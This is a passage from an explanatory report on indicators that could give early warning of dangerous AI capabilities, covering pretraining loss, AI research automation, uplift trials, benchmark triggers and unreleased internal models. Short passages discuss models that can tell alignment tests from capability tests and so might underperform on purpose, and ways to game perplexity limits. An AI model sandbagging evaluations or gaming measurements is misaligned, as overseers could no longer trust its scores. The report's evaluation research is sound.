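| Time horizon | Moderate for autonomy | Months, from the trend | Moderate | Poor without longer tasks | Good for released models |
| Direct test of a dangerous capability | High | Short, unless it scores partial progress | Moderate | Poor for hacking | Mixed |
| Human uplift trial | High for misuse, low for autonomy | Short, because trials are slow | Good | Good | Mixed |
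| Measure of AI research automation | High for AI development, low for other skills | Potentially long | Poor for counts of code | Good | Poor |
| Public milestone | Usually low | Short | Varies | None, because each happens once | Excellent |

### Pretraining loss

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to measure the result with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model the first three words and records the probability, *p*, that it assigns to "chocolate". After doing this for all *N* tokens in a text, the evaluator calculates:

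loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero. A loss of 0.9 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 41%. *Perplexity* is the same measurement expressed as *e* raised to the power of the loss.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fitted a line with one bend to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means the probability the models typically gave the correct token grew by about 2% a year before the bend and about 17% a year after it.

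The acceleration may be partly a delayed catch-up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. In that case the loss should soon fall more slowly again. The philosopher Toby Ord raises the possibility that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI's sample was small. Recent models also train on more code, which could exaggerate their progress on a sample of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested 19 open models on code, web pages and other text, and the choice of text made little difference to his results.

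Loss can give an early warning because a company can measure it before reinforcement learning turns the model into an agent. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and he published his company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI.

Loss gives very little information about which skills a model will have. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Yet METR's estimate of the models' time horizon grew about sixtyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone. GPT-5.5 had a loss similar to that of GPT-4.5, a model from more than a year earlier, but made one of the largest jumps in hacking that AISI had seen.

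*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures from Kaplan that show the same weakness. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses of about 0.90, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.88, but scored only 137. Most of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss leaves out.

A model can score better on a test and still have a worse loss, because loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model. Suppose one model answers 70% of two-choice questions correctly and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 60%. Its loss is 0.63. A second model that answers 80% correctly but is always 99% confident has a worse loss of 0.93.

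Loss is also an average over all the tokens in a sample, so a skill that matters for only a few of them, such as noticing that a bank has become suspicious, could improve greatly without visibly changing the loss.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes using loss to set limits as well as to give warning. Companies would share limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Ivanov estimates that open models with the same loss still improve by 6.9 index points a year, about half the 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If this also holds for the leading companies, and progress after pretraining continues at its usual rate, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

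A limit would also give companies a reason to make their models' perplexity look worse. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, but could be extremely capable. They still favour a limit, with auditors to look for subtler tricks. Kaplan worries that companies would shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

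### How much of AI research does AI do?

Shevlane and colleagues' list of dangerous capabilities includes AI development, and automating it could bring the others sooner. Companies most often measure this automation by counting code. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In *Notes*, METR's collection of informal research updates, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. This estimate is much smaller than eightfold because researchers also do work that the agents don't speed up as much.

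More code can also mean more bad code. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' bug fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. In *Beyond benchmarks*, Mogensen and Stockton write that Cotra prefers to count the share of code changes that AI both mostly writes and mostly reviews. That share is closer to a measure of autonomy because it tracks whether people still make the decisions. Cotra also wants to know how much high-level authority companies give to their AI systems.

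Randomised trials measure productivity more directly, by comparing work done with and without AI. In METR's 2025 trial, AI slowed down experienced software developers. A later METR trial suggested that AI sped developers up, but problems with its method make the result uncertain.

The most detailed outside assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), measured how fast the company's models were improving. METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figure as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval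 of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. On that estimate, Anthropic now makes about two years of progress in a year, and roughly 0.8 years of the extra progress comes from AI. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

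nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, offers another explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and coding agents were still too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's doubled about a year later. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have received the same benefit from reinforcement learning later. METR partly agrees, since it thinks that factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025. A second acceleration at either company, without a comparable change in training methods, would be much better evidence that AI was speeding up its own development.

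Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers advance faster. The details that would make research automation a useful indicator are often valuable to competitors.

### Predicting uplift without running another trial

Human uplift trials measure misuse more directly than any benchmark. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend testing people with ordinary tools such as a search engine, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. They define harmful capability uplift as:

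*U* = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

If 5% of people complete a task alone and 20% complete it with AI, *U* is 4. If nobody can complete it alone but some people can with AI, *U* is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model needs the closest scrutiny. The ratio can be misleading without the underlying percentages. A rise from 50% to 80% gives a *U* of only 1.6, but 30 more people in every hundred succeed, compared with 15 in the first example.

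Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so researchers use safer tasks that require similar skills. They then have to show that success at these tasks predicts success at similar ones. Trials also take months, and companies may release better models in the meantime.

Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores by regression:

predicted *U* = β₁ × score₁ + β₂ × score₂ + … + βₙ × scoreₙ

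Each β is the change in uplift associated with a one-point change in its benchmark when the other scores stay the same. If a biology benchmark has a β of 0.05, a model that scores 20 points higher on it should have a *U* that is higher by 1. Researchers would estimate the βs from past trials and run a new trial when the predicted uplift passed a set limit. They would also do occasional spot checks.

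Testing how well each benchmark predicts uplift would take far more data than anyone has published. Researchers would need to repeat the same trial, with similar participants, for many models that had all taken the same benchmarks. A common rule of thumb is ten observations for each predictor, so five benchmarks would require results for about 50 models. Vaccaro and colleagues found that existing uplift studies often had too few participants, lacked a control group or used incompatible methods. Benchmark scores also tend to rise together, which makes it hard to tell which benchmarks predict uplift.

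A single composite index would need only about ten models, but it would miss specialised skills. Either version would be least reliable for a new model that scored higher than any in the past trials, which is when a warning would matter most. The regression would be more useful for deciding which of several similar models to test than for declaring a much stronger model safe.

### Cheap tests that trigger expensive ones

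Safety policies already use a simpler version of this idea. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, an example draft for companies behind the leaders, begins with cheap benchmarks. A company can skip the expensive tests while all of its models meet three conditions:

- They score below set limits on general tests such as MMLU and MATH.
- They score below set limits on cheap tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research.
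- They have had no special training on chemical or biological data.

The draft leaves the limits blank for each company to fill in, but says they should be well below the best scores of early 2024. One of its biology tests asks about laboratory protocols. Human experts scored 79% on it and GPT-4o scored 57.4%, so a cautious company might choose a limit well below 57%.

If any condition fails, the company must test directly for the hazardous capability, for instance by having non-experts try safe tasks that resemble weapons work, with and without the model's help. It repeats the testing for any model trained with at least four times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) as the last one tested, and at least every six months. It must also halt development if it can't confirm within four weeks that its security is adequate.

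A trigger of this kind can be weak evidence of danger, as long as dangerous models rarely score below the limit. Missing a danger could kill people, while a false alarm only leads to some weeks of testing. General benchmarks probably meet this requirement for designing weapons, which takes a lot of scientific knowledge. They don't meet it for persuasion, since Hackenburg and colleagues made a small Llama model as persuasive as GPT-4o.

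The schedule can also be too slow. Mythos Preview completed about ten times as many exploits in ExploitGym as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months earlier. Testing every six months could have missed that jump unless the rule about computing power had triggered a test. Raw computing power would be a worse trigger, because Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations, far less than outsiders had assumed.

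Companies also compare new models with old ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes checking whether a model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one already judged safe enough to release. This saves effort when testing smaller models, but it can't show that a model is safe enough to release if it is better than all its predecessors.

Anthropic's current policy includes an early warning threshold for automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review in November, after seeing extensive internal data. A threshold can't prompt a quick response if well-informed reviewers are still unsure almost four months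 later whether a model has crossed it.

### Which dangers do public benchmarks cover?

The tests also have to cover the right skills. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies named in the EU's code of practice. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

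That zero partly reflects the choice of benchmarks. All six are question-and-answer tests, and Prandi and colleagues deliberately left out coding and mathematics tests. Their sample also didn't include *RepliBench*, which covers parts of self-replication, or *RE-Bench*, which covers AI research. The finding is therefore best read as a warning about well-known question-and-answer tests. A company could report excellent results on all of them without having tested for the capabilities most relevant to loss of control.

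### Can danger arrive suddenly after smooth progress?

A serious objection to all these indicators is that they can rise smoothly while the danger appears suddenly. This can happen when an operation needs several skills and a model lacks only one. Suppose a fraud requires planning, coding, persuasion and passing identity checks, and a model has a 95% chance of success at each of the first three but only 10% at the last. If the chances are independent, the fraud succeeds about 9% of the time.

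Now suppose the model's chance of passing the checks rises to 90%. Its average score across the four skills increases from 74% to 94%, which looks like ordinary progress, but the fraud succeeds 77% of the time. If its coding had improved from 95% to 99% instead, the chance of success would hardly have changed. A new record in a skill that is already strong, as mathematics now is, can therefore matter much less than mediocre progress in a weak one.

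Evaluators can track the weakest of the skills an operation requires, as well as the average. The Frontier Model Forum calls tests of the weakest skill bottleneck assessments. They work only if evaluators have correctly identified what the operation requires, and a model may still find a way around a step it fails. Bottleneck assessments are therefore better at showing that a model has overcome an obstacle than at proving that the remaining obstacles will stop it. Evaluators also need to test the whole operation occasionally to find routes they had not considered.

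A model might also hide a skill by deliberately doing badly on a test. In METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit and colleagues report that recent models are getting better at telling alignment tests from capability tests, often because the environment looks fake. This makes a low score less reassuring, though it doesn't show that the models underperform on purpose.

### Models that outsiders never see

Public indicators can also be out of date because a company's best model may not be public. The lowest point on Anthropic's loss curve is a system it uses internally but has not released. A company with a large lead could release products only slightly better than its competitors' and use a much stronger model to speed up its research. The public index would then not reflect the most important progress.

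Cotra proposes that companies publish their highest internal benchmark scores for skills such as hacking and software engineering on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, whether or not they are releasing anything. Companies already have many of these scores, so publishing them would take little extra work, and the fixed schedule would stop companies from announcing results only when it suits them.

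Three months between reports is still a long time at the current pace. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of about 1.8 in that time. The scores would also have to come from tests on which models can still score higher, and outsiders would need to know how hard the company tried to get the best result. Kaplan suggests that auditors working inside companies could verify measurements on models that outsiders can't use. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that these auditors also need a firm right to publish what they find.

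Some of the best indicators, such as productivity gains and incidents of misaligned behaviour, are commercially sensitive. Companies could give their figures to a third party that published only an industry average, but Cotra thinks there are so few leading companies that people would guess each one's figures. A government agency could collect the data in confidence, as central banks do with financial information. She doubts that a small agency could interpret the evidence quickly enough or persuade others to act on data they couldn't see, and compares this to fighting COVID-19 with infection figures known only to the government. Her objection is strongest for new measures such as AI's share of research, because nobody yet knows how to interpret them and outside researchers could find mistakes if the data were public. Confidential reporting makes more sense for details that would help someone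 copy a training method.
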